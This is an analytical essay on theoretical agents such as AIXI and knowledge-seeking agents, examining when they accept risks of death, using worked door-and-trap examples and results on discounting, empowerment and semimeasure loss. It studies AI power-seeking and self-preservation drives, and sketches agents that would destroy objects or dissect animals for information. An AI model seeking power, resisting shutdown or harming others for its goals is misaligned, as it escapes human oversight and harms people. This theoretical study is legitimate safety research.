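A larger gap in the case for drawing conclusions about danger is that both statements about the knowledge-seeker, on the box and on survival, concern an "optimal, non-learning" version that knows the true environment in full, including every hazard. This agent plans with the true probabilities but still scores itself by how much weight its history would refute for a learner. Ring and Orseau expected learning agents to behave like their informed counterparts in the long run, but they offered this only as an expectation. A learner would also have to survive long enough to reach that point.

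Later papers treated parts of this problem more formally. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined when an agent's power to modify itself is harmless, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined death mathematically.

### Does curiosity keep options open?

More recently, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argued in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an agent will seek power over its surroundings, even without a reward for doing so, because it acts to reduce uncertainty and keep many options open. Their argument leads to a similar conclusion, because such an agent would avoid fatal states, where it has no options.

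Their central quantity is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the results. It measures how many distinguishable futures the agent can bring about. If its actions lead reliably to four different outcomes, its empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a fatal state, where actions make no difference, empowerment is zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi work with Self-AIXI, a reward-maximizer that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let $\zeta$ be its prediction of its own behaviour and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. Over the next $k$ steps, and leaving out the averaging over histories, their formula is

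$$\text{variational empowerment}=-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)+I(\text{actions};\text{future})$$

They argue that as the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergences go to zero, so variational empowerment rises. They conclude from this that the agent maximizes empowerment.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. When the divergences vanish, variational empowerment equals the mutual information, but the mutual information need not increase. An agent in a fatal state could have $\zeta=\pi^*$ and an empowerment of zero. The previous step in the argument also has a problem, because the cited theorem from earlier work shows that the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the best value, and two policies can have the same value without choosing the same actions.

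Hayashi and Takahashi's most concrete case is a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and the other with few. By definition, an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results "primarily conceptual" and report no experiments. They extend the warning about power-seeking to an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity, which is close to a knowledge-seeker, but they do not analyse such an agent separately.

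Curiosity and control can also conflict. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* defines knowledge-seeking through the mutual information between future sensor readings and the unknown parameters of the environment, for a given course of action. Empowerment concerns the link between actions and outcomes. KL-KSA would choose a raft drifting down an unexplored river, where it could control almost nothing but would keep learning, over a workshop full of familiar tools, where it would have plenty of control but nothing to learn.

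A weaker claim about options does hold for a knowledge-seeker, even without a theory of empowerment. Suppose the agent can do everything from position A that it could do from position B, with the same results and within the same time, and more. The largest expected gain from A is then at least as large as the largest from B, because adding policies to a set cannot lower its maximum. This explains why the agent visits the ten rooms before it goes through the one-way door, provided it has time for both. The claim does not apply to the workshop and the raft, because neither offers everything the other does.

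### When survival has nothing left to serve

A knowledge-seeker has reason to stay alive only to the extent that it expects to learn more. In the building with the shaft, an agent that has seen all ten rooms and has nothing else to learn expects to gain zero bits from any action, so jumping is as good as standing still. Ring and Orseau specify in a footnote that their agents break ties "lexicographically", which means they choose the tied action that comes first in a fixed order, so the agent jumps if "jump" comes before "stay".

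A universal agent may never face an exact tie between jumping and not jumping, because there are always hypotheses it has not ruled out. But its expected loss from jumping shrinks as it has less left to learn.

The case for caution also depends on the agent knowing what the shaft contains. Suppose the agent thinks the shaft is equally likely to end in permanent darkness or lead to a lit tunnel. If it can still see which is true after jumping, the jump is worth one bit, as much as a visit to any of the rooms.

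## Why would an agent that values only information enter a state that may kill it?

A knowledge-seeking agent will enter a possibly fatal state when it expects to learn more from entering it than it would lose by dying. It would lose only the information it could otherwise have gathered, and that amount tends to shrink as the agent learns. The agent therefore has reason to delay a dangerous test, sometimes for a long time, but no reason to refuse it forever.

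### One door and three safe facts

An invented example, which is an illustration and not a published experiment, shows how a knowledge-seeker weighs learning against survival in a simple case.

A door leads to a trap with probability $p$ and otherwise to a safe, empty room. The trap holds nothing to learn, and the agent can never leave it. The agent sees which of the two it has entered, even if it is trapped, so the expected information gain from opening the door is the entropy $H(p)$, which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$. Elsewhere the agent can safely learn three other facts, one per step, each worth one bit. A bit loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

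With $p=0.5$, the agent can learn the safe facts and then open the door, or open the door and then learn the facts if it survives:

$$\text{facts first: }1+0.9+0.81+0.729=3.44$$

$$\text{door first: }1+0.5\,(0.9+0.81+0.729)=2.22$$

The agent learns the three facts before opening the door, because opening it first would carry an even chance of losing them all. Once it has learned them, opening the door is worth $H(p)$ bits and staying out is worth nothing, so the agent opens it. It would do so even at $p=0.99$, where opening the door is worth only 0.08 bits. Opening the door is worth nothing only when the agent is already certain of the answer, as with the known trap that Orseau and colleagues showed their agent avoiding.

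The agent does not expect the door to seem any safer if it waits. Cohen and colleagues (2020) note that a Bayesian agent cannot predict the direction in which its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. Its expected future estimate of $p$ therefore equals its present estimate, but how much it has to lose changes while it waits.

### The price of dying

Let $R$ be the discounted information available to a survivor that never opens the door. Opening the door takes one step, after which the agent still has access to $R$ only if it survives. Opening now is therefore better than never opening when

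$$H(p)+\gamma(1-p)R>R$$

Moving $R$ to one side splits the cost into two parts:

$$H(p)>\underbrace{(1-\gamma)R}_{\text{delay}}+\underbrace{\gamma pR}_{\text{risk of death}}$$

With three facts left, $R$ is 2.71 bits. By opening the door, the agent loses 0.27 bits to delay and 1.22 to the risk of death, which is more than the one bit it gains. With one fact left, $R$ is 1 and the total loss falls to 0.55, so opening now is better than never opening. The agent still waits, because taking the last fact first and then opening the door yields 1.9 bits instead of 1.45.

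To find out when the door comes before a safe fact worth $b$ bits, one can compare the two orders directly. Everything that follows both steps has the same value either way, so it drops out. The door comes first when $H(p)+\gamma(1-p)b$ exceeds $b+\gamma H(p)$, or

$$b<\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\,H(p)$$

The table gives this threshold in bits. The agent opens the door before it bothers with any safe fact worth less.

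| Probability of the trap | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The agent takes the test sooner when the world is nearly exhausted, because the remaining facts eventually fall below the threshold. It also takes the test sooner when its horizon is short. At $\gamma=0.5$, where 99 per cent of the weight falls within seven steps, the agent would rather face even odds of death than collect half a bit safely. At $\gamma=0.99$ it would first collect every fact worth more than a fiftieth of a bit. Patience also affects which risks the agent prefers. The impatient agent most prefers the door with even odds, because its outcome is the most uncertain, while the most patient agent in the table prefers the door with a 1 per cent risk to the one with even odds.

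Leike and Hutter define knowledge-seekers with a finite lifetime instead of a discount. If that lifetime ends at a fixed step, the agent has no future information to lose when it takes its last action. It would then open a door with even odds of death rather than learn a safe fact worth 0.9 bits, even if much of the world remained unexplored.

An agent that does not discount the future might never open the door. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker values only what it will know a fixed number of steps from now, and that date moves forward with each step. If the door is the only thing left to explore, opening it now and opening it a little later are always equally good, so the agent could postpone it forever, depending on how it breaks ties. A discounting agent has no such tie because it values an answer today more than the same answer tomorrow.

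The agent's choice also depends on what the safe room contains. Suppose it holds a chart that a survivor can read in one step. In the original example, with $p=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and all three facts still unlearned, a chart of more than 11 bits leads the agent to open the door before collecting the safe facts instead of after. With a 12-bit chart, it expects 7.50 bits from opening the door at once and 7.38 from collecting the facts first. It therefore accepts an even chance of death on its first step, even though it could still learn three facts safely.

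### Why the agent runs out of safer things to do

An agent with only three facts to learn soon runs out of them. A universal agent also runs out of safe questions to pursue if its prior has finite entropy, even though it considers infinitely many hypotheses. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) contains a proof that shows why. The paper is about a reward-seeker that explores to gain information, but this part of the argument applies to any Bayesian agent.

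The expected information gain up to step $T$ is an average, over all hypotheses, of how much each would gain in weight if it were true:

$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})}{w(\nu\mid h_{<t})}\Big]$$

The belief on top of the fraction at one step is the belief at the bottom at the next. When one adds the logarithms, everything cancels except the final belief and the initial one. The final belief cannot exceed 1, so

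$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{1:T})}{w(\nu)}\Big]\le\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}=\mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

The agent cannot expect to learn more than the entropy of its prior, however long it lives and whatever it does. The same limit applies at any later time, with the agent's current beliefs in place of the prior. The most information it can expect to lose by dying is therefore the entropy of its current beliefs.

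On average this ceiling falls with each percept, but $R$ itself need not fall smoothly. Leike points out that the information-seeking value can rise from one step to the next, by an amount that has no fixed bound. An agent that thinks it has little left to learn may discover that there is much more, so dying would again lose it a lot of information.

As a rough illustration, suppose an agent has 20 bits of uncertainty about everything except the door, and its world consists of independent facts that each take one step to learn. With even odds and $\gamma=0.9$, it postpones the door only while some safe fact is expected to yield at least 0.18 bits. It therefore expects to postpone the door for at most 110 steps, which is 20 bits divided by the threshold.

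The bound is an average over all the worlds the agent considers possible, so it may not hold in the true world. If the agent initially gave the true world a weight of $w(\mu)$, the guarantee for that world is weaker by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$. With a weight of one in a thousand, the limit becomes 110,000 steps.

The budget has a stronger consequence for an agent with geometric discounting. If $g_t$ is the gain it expects from step $t$ and $V^*_t$ the discounted total it expects from then on, then each $g_t$ contributes to $V^*_t$, to $\gamma^{-1}$ times less of a share one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Adding up these shares over the agent's whole life gives at most

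$$\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{1-\gamma}$$

on average, so $V^*_t$ must approach zero with probability 1. Opening the door is one of the agent's options as long as the door is within reach, which means that $V^*_t$ can never be lower than $H(p)$. An agent that stays near the door thus cannot remain at even odds forever and leave it shut. Either it opens the door, or it becomes practically certain of the answer by other means, or it loses access to the door.

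If the door really is fatal, the agent cannot become certain that it is safe, because its belief in the true environment never approaches zero. The agent can only become certain that the door is fatal, and it may have no safe way to find that out.

### Priors without a budget, and doubts that never end

The plain universal prior, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy and so provides no budget. Cohen and colleagues avoid the difficulty with slightly different weights, proportional to

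$$2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this halves a hypothesis's weight one extra time for every hundred bits of program length. The change barely affects short programs, but it makes the entropy finite. The stated reason for it is that it "facilitates analysis".

A discounting agent whose sensors can register only finitely many percepts can lose only a finite amount of expected information by dying. If there are $n$ possible percepts, each one gives the agent at most $\log_2 n$ bits on average, so $R$, the discounted total it expects to lose, is at most $\log_2 n/(1-\gamma)$. For an agent that sees a single binary digit at each step, with $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 10 bits.

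The infinite-entropy agent also stops waiting eventually. For any prior over a countable class, a Bayesian agent's beliefs converge with probability 1, by a standard theorem about martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. The agent therefore cannot go on forever expecting its beliefs to move by some fixed amount. With finitely many percepts and geometric discounting, its expected future learning goes to zero, just as it does with a finite budget. However, no calculation like the one that gave 110 steps is available to show how long this takes.

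If an agent has neither a discount nor a finite budget, $R$ may be infinite, and so may half of $R$. In that case, the condition for opening the door compares two infinite quantities and can't determine whether the agent should open it.

Some hypotheses also can never be ruled out. In a simulation by Aslanides, KL-KSA was still exploring a grid of tiles at step 200, long after it had visited every tile it could reach. The grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward on only three visits in four, so a visit without a reward could not prove that a tile had no dispenser. An agent that knew this rate and started with even odds that a tile had a dispenser would put the chance at 1 in 5 after one visit without a reward and at about 1 in 1,000 after five. Over those five visits, its uncertainty would drop from 1 bit to about 0.01 bits, but it would never reach zero.

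These doubts preserve the value of both staying alive and running dangerous tests. When the agent loses almost nothing by delaying, opening the door is better than never opening it if $R$ is less than $H(p)/p$, the information gained per unit of risk. This ratio is 2 bits at $p=0.5$, 8.1 at $p=0.01$ and 11.4 at $p=0.001$. Small risks therefore yield more information per unit of risk than large ones, so an agent that refuses a 50% risk of death may still accept a long series of small risks.

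A universal agent can have reason to keep opening a door that has been harmless so far. For every number $n$, it gives some weight to the hypothesis that the door kills on opening number $n$, and no run of safe openings can refute all of these hypotheses. The agent may return whenever resolving the remaining doubt is worth more to it than anything else it could do. By its own initial estimate, the total risk from all its visits can never exceed the probability that the door is lethal at some point. If that probability was 2 per cent, the agent could plan to open the door forever and still expect a 98 per cent chance of surviving. If opening number 1,000 does kill, each of the 999 safe openings before it will have lowered the agent's estimate of the probability that the door is ever lethal.

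### Breaking an object to see inside

Death is the extreme case of a more general cost. Suppose an irreversible act is expected to yield $g$ bits, and with probability $p$ it removes $L$ bits from what the agent could later learn. It is better than never acting when

$$g>(1-\gamma)R+\gamma pL$$

For the fatal door, $L$ is all of $R$. If the act destroys an object but leaves the agent unharmed, $L$ covers only what the agent could still have learned from the intact object.

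Suppose an agent can study a sealed clock by listening to it or prying it open. Listening gives the agent one bit a day for four days. Prying the clock open reveals eight bits but ruins it. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, listening for four days and then prying the clock open has an expected value of 8.69 bits, compared with 8 for prying it open immediately. If the mechanism held 20 bits, the agent would break the clock on the first day, because waiting a day would reduce the discounted value of opening it by two bits and add only one bit from listening. In general, the agent listens for another day only if that day provides more than a tenth of the information it would get from opening the clock.

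When the agent counts the information it would lose by destroying something, it also leaves out anything it can learn another way. If the gears reveal how the clock would have ticked, breaking the clock loses no information about its ticking. An agent that owns two identical copies of a book can burn one to study the flame and lose only time. By the same reasoning, it spares a living animal from dissection only while observing the animal's behaviour yields more information than delaying the dissection loses. The agent's utility function doesn't include the value of the clock, the book or the animal to anyone else.

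Damage to the agent itself falls between these cases. Ring and Orseau's survival agent learns to avoid an action that deletes its program for a single step. A knowledge-seeker would lose only one step of learning each time it took that action. With $R=2.71$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it would lose 0.24 bits, a tenth of what it would lose from permanent deletion, so the action would need to offer much less information to be worthwhile.

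### Mistakes and accepted risks

An agent that dies after going through a door may have misjudged the danger or understood it perfectly. If it put the risk at 1 per cent when the door was a trap, it was unlucky in its prior or its evidence, and better evidence might have saved it.

Bayesian updating limits how badly evidence can mislead the agent. Cohen and colleagues show in the 2019 paper that the reciprocal of the agent's belief in the true environment is a martingale, so the chance of this belief ever falling to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. If an agent in front of a trapped door considers only the hypotheses "trap" and "safe", and starts at even odds, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever becoming 95 per cent sure that the door is safe.

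No such protection exists against a risk that the agent has judged correctly. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether to put a trap behind the door, and the agent knows this, so its estimate of 0.5 is correct. If a hundred such agents each face their own door and have nothing else to learn, all of them open it and about fifty die, though none has made an error by its own standards. Sharper reasoning or a better prior would not have changed the outcome, because the agents already judged the danger correctly and valued their survival only for what they could still learn.

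A window in the door would help if it showed the answer clearly, because the agent could then get its bit without entering. An unreliable window helps less. Suppose the agent has looked once through a window that is right nine times in ten, and has seen a trap. Its estimate of the risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but opening the door would still yield $H(0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits. If the agent instead looked again, gaining 0.21 bits, and opened the door on the next step to settle the remaining doubt, the plan would be worth 0.44 bits in total with $\gamma=0.9$. An agent with nothing else to learn therefore does better by opening the door immediately, even though it correctly believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of never coming out.

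## How does the mathematical treatment of death change the agent's choice?

In the door example, a trapped agent could still see that it was trapped. If death instead ends all percepts, the agent can learn from the door only by surviving, and its choice depends on how its utility function scores a history that ends. Depending on that score, death can be either the worst or the best possible outcome for Square-KSA.

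### Programs that stop

A universal agent's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output. For example, a program might print "light" a thousand times and then search for a number with some unusual property before printing again. If no such number exists, it searches forever and prints nothing more. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that no algorithm can identify all such programs, so a universal predictor has to include them.

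A hypothesis that may fall silent is a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, a semimeasure gives a string the probability that the output starts with it, and an output can start that way and then end. The missing probability is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

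If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to hypotheses that are certain to produce another percept and 0.1 to a program that has just stopped producing them, the mixture has a loss of 0.1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. A policy can choose an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again.

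### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter compared this kind of death, in which percepts stop, with a death-state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever whatever it does. They proved that, for a reward-maximizer, a policy's value is the same in both models if the death percept carries a reward of zero. A reward-maximizer that plans with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of zero, even though nobody specified that reward in its design.

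Death is equivalent to a reward of zero, so whether the agent avoids it depends on the other rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make the agent seek death instead of avoiding it, although the same change would make no difference to an immortal agent. Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use negative rewards as a safety measure, since the AI would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, but they acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also pose risks.

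They also proved that an agent becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk. Let $\mu$ be an environment with a 10 per cent chance of death at every step, and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ an otherwise identical environment without the danger. Each step the agent survives multiplies its belief in $\mu$, relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by 0.9. If it considers only these two environments and starts at even odds, after 50 steps it is 99.5 per cent sure that it lives in the safe one, even if it does not. Only its own death would be evidence against this, and it cannot learn from that. The reasoning is sound in a limited sense, because if half of a large group of agents started in each environment, 99.5 per cent of those still alive after 50 steps would be in the safe one.

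In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death goes to zero for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for other actions. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent beside a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether the jump would kill it.

### When living has a negative score

Martin and colleagues studied only agents with rewards. Applying their reading to knowledge-seekers is an inference from the definitions, and the result differs for each agent.

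The Square utility, $-\xi(e)$, is negative for every percept the agent can receive. If utility is zero after death, the agent therefore does better by dying than by surviving. The Shannon utility, $-\log_2\xi(e)$, is never negative, so dying immediately is never better than surviving.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 knows that it will watch fair coin flips forever. The discount weights add up to 10. The table compares this life with the two kinds of death. It includes a version of Square-KSA whose utility is $1-\xi(e)$. The Shannon and KL values are in bits.

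| Known future | Square, $-\xi$ | Square, $1-\xi$ | Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin at every step | −5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| No further percepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same percept forever | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant that separates the two versions of Square-KSA matters only if the agent might die. In general, adding $c$ to the utility of every percept changes a policy's value by

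$$c\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr(\text{a percept arrives at step }t+k)$$

If every percept is certain to arrive, the constant $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so it cannot affect the agent's choice. If some policies are more dangerous than others, the constant acts as a reward for staying alive. With $c=0.5$, Square-KSA is indifferent between dying and watching the coin, and it prefers death to watching anything more predictable.

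The version with $-\xi$ prefers termination to survival, however much it could learn by surviving. Even in a world that revealed a new fact with 256 equally likely answers at every step, and so provided eight bits of knowledge each time, the value of surviving would be about −0.04, below the zero assigned to termination.

The table also shows that the equivalence between silent death and a death-state does not carry over to this agent. A designer can give the death percept a reward of zero, but a knowledge-seeker's utility depends on how predictable the percept is. For the original Square-KSA, an endless, fully predictable percept is the worst possible future, while silence is the best. Ring and Orseau assumed that an agent whose code the environment had overwritten would keep receiving a predictable input, so they did not need to consider silence.

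KL-KSA gives all three futures the same value because it has nothing to learn in any of them.

### When only survivors learn

Silence changes what KL-KSA expects to learn from the door. Suppose opening it leads to silent death with probability $p$ and to a safe, empty room otherwise. A survivor's belief that the door is safe rises from $1-p$ to 1, which is a divergence of $\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$. The agent expects to survive with probability $1-p$, so the test is worth

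$$(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This is one of the two terms in the entropy $H(p)$, which is the value of the test when the trap is visible. The missing term, $p\log_2\frac{1}{p}$, is what the agent would have learned by seeing the trap.

If KL-KSA instead measures information by the drop in entropy, a survivor's uncertainty falls from $H(p)$ to zero, and the test is worth $(1-p)H(p)$. With silent death, the two measures no longer have the same average:

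| Expected gain from opening the door, in bits | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the trap | 0.081 | 1 | 0.081 |
| Silent death, divergence of beliefs | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| Silent death, drop in entropy | 0.080 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |

An agent that measures information gain by divergence gets more from a door with a 99 per cent risk of death than from one with a 1 per cent risk, because surviving would overturn nearly everything it believed about the more dangerous door. An agent that measures the drop in entropy strongly prefers the safer door. Definitions of information gain that look interchangeable can therefore lead to opposite choices.

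Silent death also makes the agent wait longer. At even odds and a discount factor of 0.9, it opens the door before learning a safe fact only if that fact is worth less than 0.09 bits, compared with 0.18 if death were not silent. But opening the door still has positive value unless death is certain, so the agent eventually opens it, as it would if it could see the trap. Likewise, KL-KSA's doubt about the cliff jump gives it a reason to jump once it has learned everything else, whereas AIXI can leave that doubt unresolved forever.

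The choice of value formula can make an agent treat a visible death as a silent one. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that the older, "iterative" formula for AIXI counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward and then nothing, but the interaction continues. An agent using the older formula chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a "recursive" formula that counts every reward the agent receives before the end, and Martin and colleagues also used this version. If a knowledge-seeker used the older formula, the information from a glimpse of the trap just before the end would not be counted, and the door at even odds would have a value of 0.5 bits instead of 1.

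### Surprise at being alive

Shannon-KSA has a further problem, because a percept that might not have arrived is surprising even if its content is not. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that looks one step ahead and has two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, action $\alpha$ produces the percept 0 with probability 0.1. Under the other, it produces the percept 1 with probability 0.1. Action $\beta$ produces 0 with probability 0.5 under both. In all other cases the interaction ends. Only $\alpha$ can tell the agent which hypothesis is true, but the unnormalized Shannon values favour $\beta$:

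$$\alpha:\ -2\times 0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.432\qquad\qquad \beta:\ -0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$$

The agent therefore chooses $\beta$, from which it learns nothing. KL-KSA would choose $\alpha$, which has an expected gain of 0.1 bits by the divergence measure, against zero for $\beta$. Because KL-KSA looks only one step ahead in this example, the 90 per cent chance that $\alpha$ will end the interaction does not lower the value it assigns to $\alpha$.

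The effect can make danger itself attractive, though this extension is an inference and not part of Leike and Hutter's example. Suppose an agent can sit in a quiet room where it always sees the same thing, or play a game that shows the same thing but has a known 50 per cent chance of ending everything at each step. The quiet room is worth nothing to Shannon-KSA. Each round of the game is worth 0.5 bits, because surviving it is a surprise. If $V$ is the value of playing forever with a discount factor of 0.9, then

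$$V=0.5\,(1+0.9V)\approx 0.91$$

Shannon-KSA would never choose certain death over continued life, but it would choose repeated Russian roulette over a dull life. KL-KSA gains nothing from the game because it already knows the odds, so surviving a round does not change its beliefs.

The usual remedy is to normalize the mixture by dividing each percept's probability by the total:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(e)=\frac{\xi(e)}{\sum_{e'}\xi(e')}$$

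In Leike and Hutter's example, $\alpha$ is then worth one bit and $\beta$ is worth nothing, so the agent chooses correctly. In his thesis, Leike avoids the problem by assuming from the start that the mixture's probabilities add up to 1.

Normalizing the mixture stops the agent from seeking danger for its own sake, but when the missing probability stands for death, it also makes the agent ignore the risk of dying silently. An agent that plans with $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ treats the next percept as certain to arrive. Suppose a door has a 99 per cent chance of silent death and otherwise leads to a chart with 12 bits of unknown facts. Normalization removes the hypotheses that predict silence, so Shannon-KSA values the door at the full 12 bits. It also does not count what it would lose the chance to learn elsewhere if it died.

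### Is the missing probability really death?

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to general utility functions that explicitly assign a value to every complete history, whether it goes on forever or stops. A semimeasure then corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, and the agent maximizes expected utility under that distribution. They require the utility function to be continuous, so events far enough in the future must make almost no difference to its value. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that can collect a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ by acting at step $t$ always does better by waiting one more step.

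Wyeth and Hutter write that their framework covers Orseau's Square and Shannon agents, but their formal definition requires non-negative utility, and the Square utility can be negative. There are two ways to fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the utility of every percept gives a life of watching the coin a value of 5 and immediate death a value of 0. Adding 10 to the total utility of every history, including those that end, instead gives the coin a value of 5 and immediate death a value of 10. The first agent avoids death and the second seeks it, but both versions satisfy the requirement, so whoever writes the utility function must choose between them.

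Their "perilous" environment shows how a reward-maximizer weighs the same kind of risk. At each step, action 1 pays a reward of 1 safely, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times 2\times 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

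The sum assumes that an agent does not receive the reward for the step on which it dies. If the environment gave the reward before ending, action 2 would be worth 4/3 and would be the better choice. For a knowledge-seeker at the door, it also matters whether the agent receives its last percept before dying.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that semimeasure loss represents death at all. A program that stops printing may simply have nothing more to predict, which says little about whether the agent will survive. In Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions*, he writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. The alternative is to treat the loss as ignorance. The semimeasure then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set, each of which hands out the missing probability among possible continuations in a different way. The agent evaluates a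 policy by the worst distribution in the set:

$$\min_{p\,\in\,\text{credal set}}\mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so this pessimistic agent behaves like one that treats the loss as death. The two readings differ when zero is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the worst that can follow a missing prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3, so the pessimistic agent chooses the action that an agent treating the loss as death would reject.

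The ignorance reading would remove the problem of sign for knowledge-seekers, although Wyeth and Hutter do not draw this conclusion. Every continuation in the credal set goes on forever, so adding a constant to the utility of each percept adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Shannon-KSA and both versions of Square-KSA would treat a missing prediction as the start of the most predictable future possible, which is the outcome they rank lowest.

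However, this caution comes from the pessimism, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An optimistic Shannon-KSA would instead imagine the most surprising continuation and might seek out the places where its predictions run out. The ignorance reading also allows that the agent can die, but an agent that considers only endless continuations cannot represent its percepts stopping.

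### An agent outside its world

Both readings assume that the agent's reasoning is safe from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change how they think.

A knowledge-seeker built the same way could misjudge its own destruction. Suppose a crash would destroy the computer that runs the agent but leave its camera recording an unexplored landscape. The agent's hypotheses predict what the camera will record, so its formula would count those recordings as future learning, even though the agent would no longer be running to learn from them. This is also an inference, since Wyeth and Hutter discuss AIXI and not knowledge-seekers.

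An obvious alternative is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI" and show that the change can harm its learning. In their test environment, each percept just repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI's predictions may never converge to this simple rule. Normalizing the mixture solves the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it also works in stochastic ones, and whether joint AIXI would ever itself choose the actions that prevent it from learning the rule.

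Joint AIXI still does not plan for the loss of its ability to act. Its mixture can lose probability at the agent's turn as well as the environment's, and one could read the loss at the agent's turn as a chance that the agent will fail to act. But joint AIXI evaluates an action by considering only which percepts would follow if it took that action, so the calculation leaves out the chance that it would never get to act.

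## How does a Bayes-optimal reward maximizer treat the same risk?

AIXI enters a possibly fatal state only if it expects more reward from entering than from staying out. If it keeps earning reward outside, it may never have a reason to reconsider, because it can collect the same reward at every step. A knowledge-seeker can learn each fact only once, so its reason to wait eventually runs out.

### AIXI at the door

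Suppose AIXI stands in front of the earlier door and earns a reward of 0.5 for every step it stays outside. The safe room now pays 1 per step forever, and the trap pays 0 forever. The trap again has probability $p$. With values normalized as before, staying outside is worth 0.5, and entering is worth

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times 0=1-p$$

AIXI therefore enters if $p$ is below one half. The discount factor, which made a large difference to the knowledge-seeker's choice at its door, does not affect AIXI's choice, because each option's expected reward is the same at every step.

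At $p=0.6$, AIXI values staying outside at 0.5 and opening the door at 0.4, so it stays outside. Each step outside brings another 0.5 but no evidence about the door, so AIXI makes the same choice at every later step. A knowledge-seeker in the same place would first learn everything it could safely learn, then open the door.

At $p=0.4$, AIXI is less cautious than the knowledge-seeker. It goes through the door on its first step because waiting would only delay the better reward, whereas the knowledge-seeker with three safe facts to learn would learn them first. If a hundred AIXIs each faced a separate door and the estimate of 0.4 were correct, about forty would be in the trap after one step.

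More generally, if AIXI receives reward $s$ per step by staying outside, it enters when $p<1-s$. An agent that receives 0.9 outside refuses any risk above 10 per cent, while one that receives 0.1 accepts risks of up to 90 per cent. AIXI therefore becomes more careful as it gets better at earning rewards outside, because it has more to lose. If the reward outside fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the agent that refused at $p=0.6$ would enter. If rewards outside were negative, it could prefer certain death, as the work on death and suicide showed.

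### What is an answer worth?

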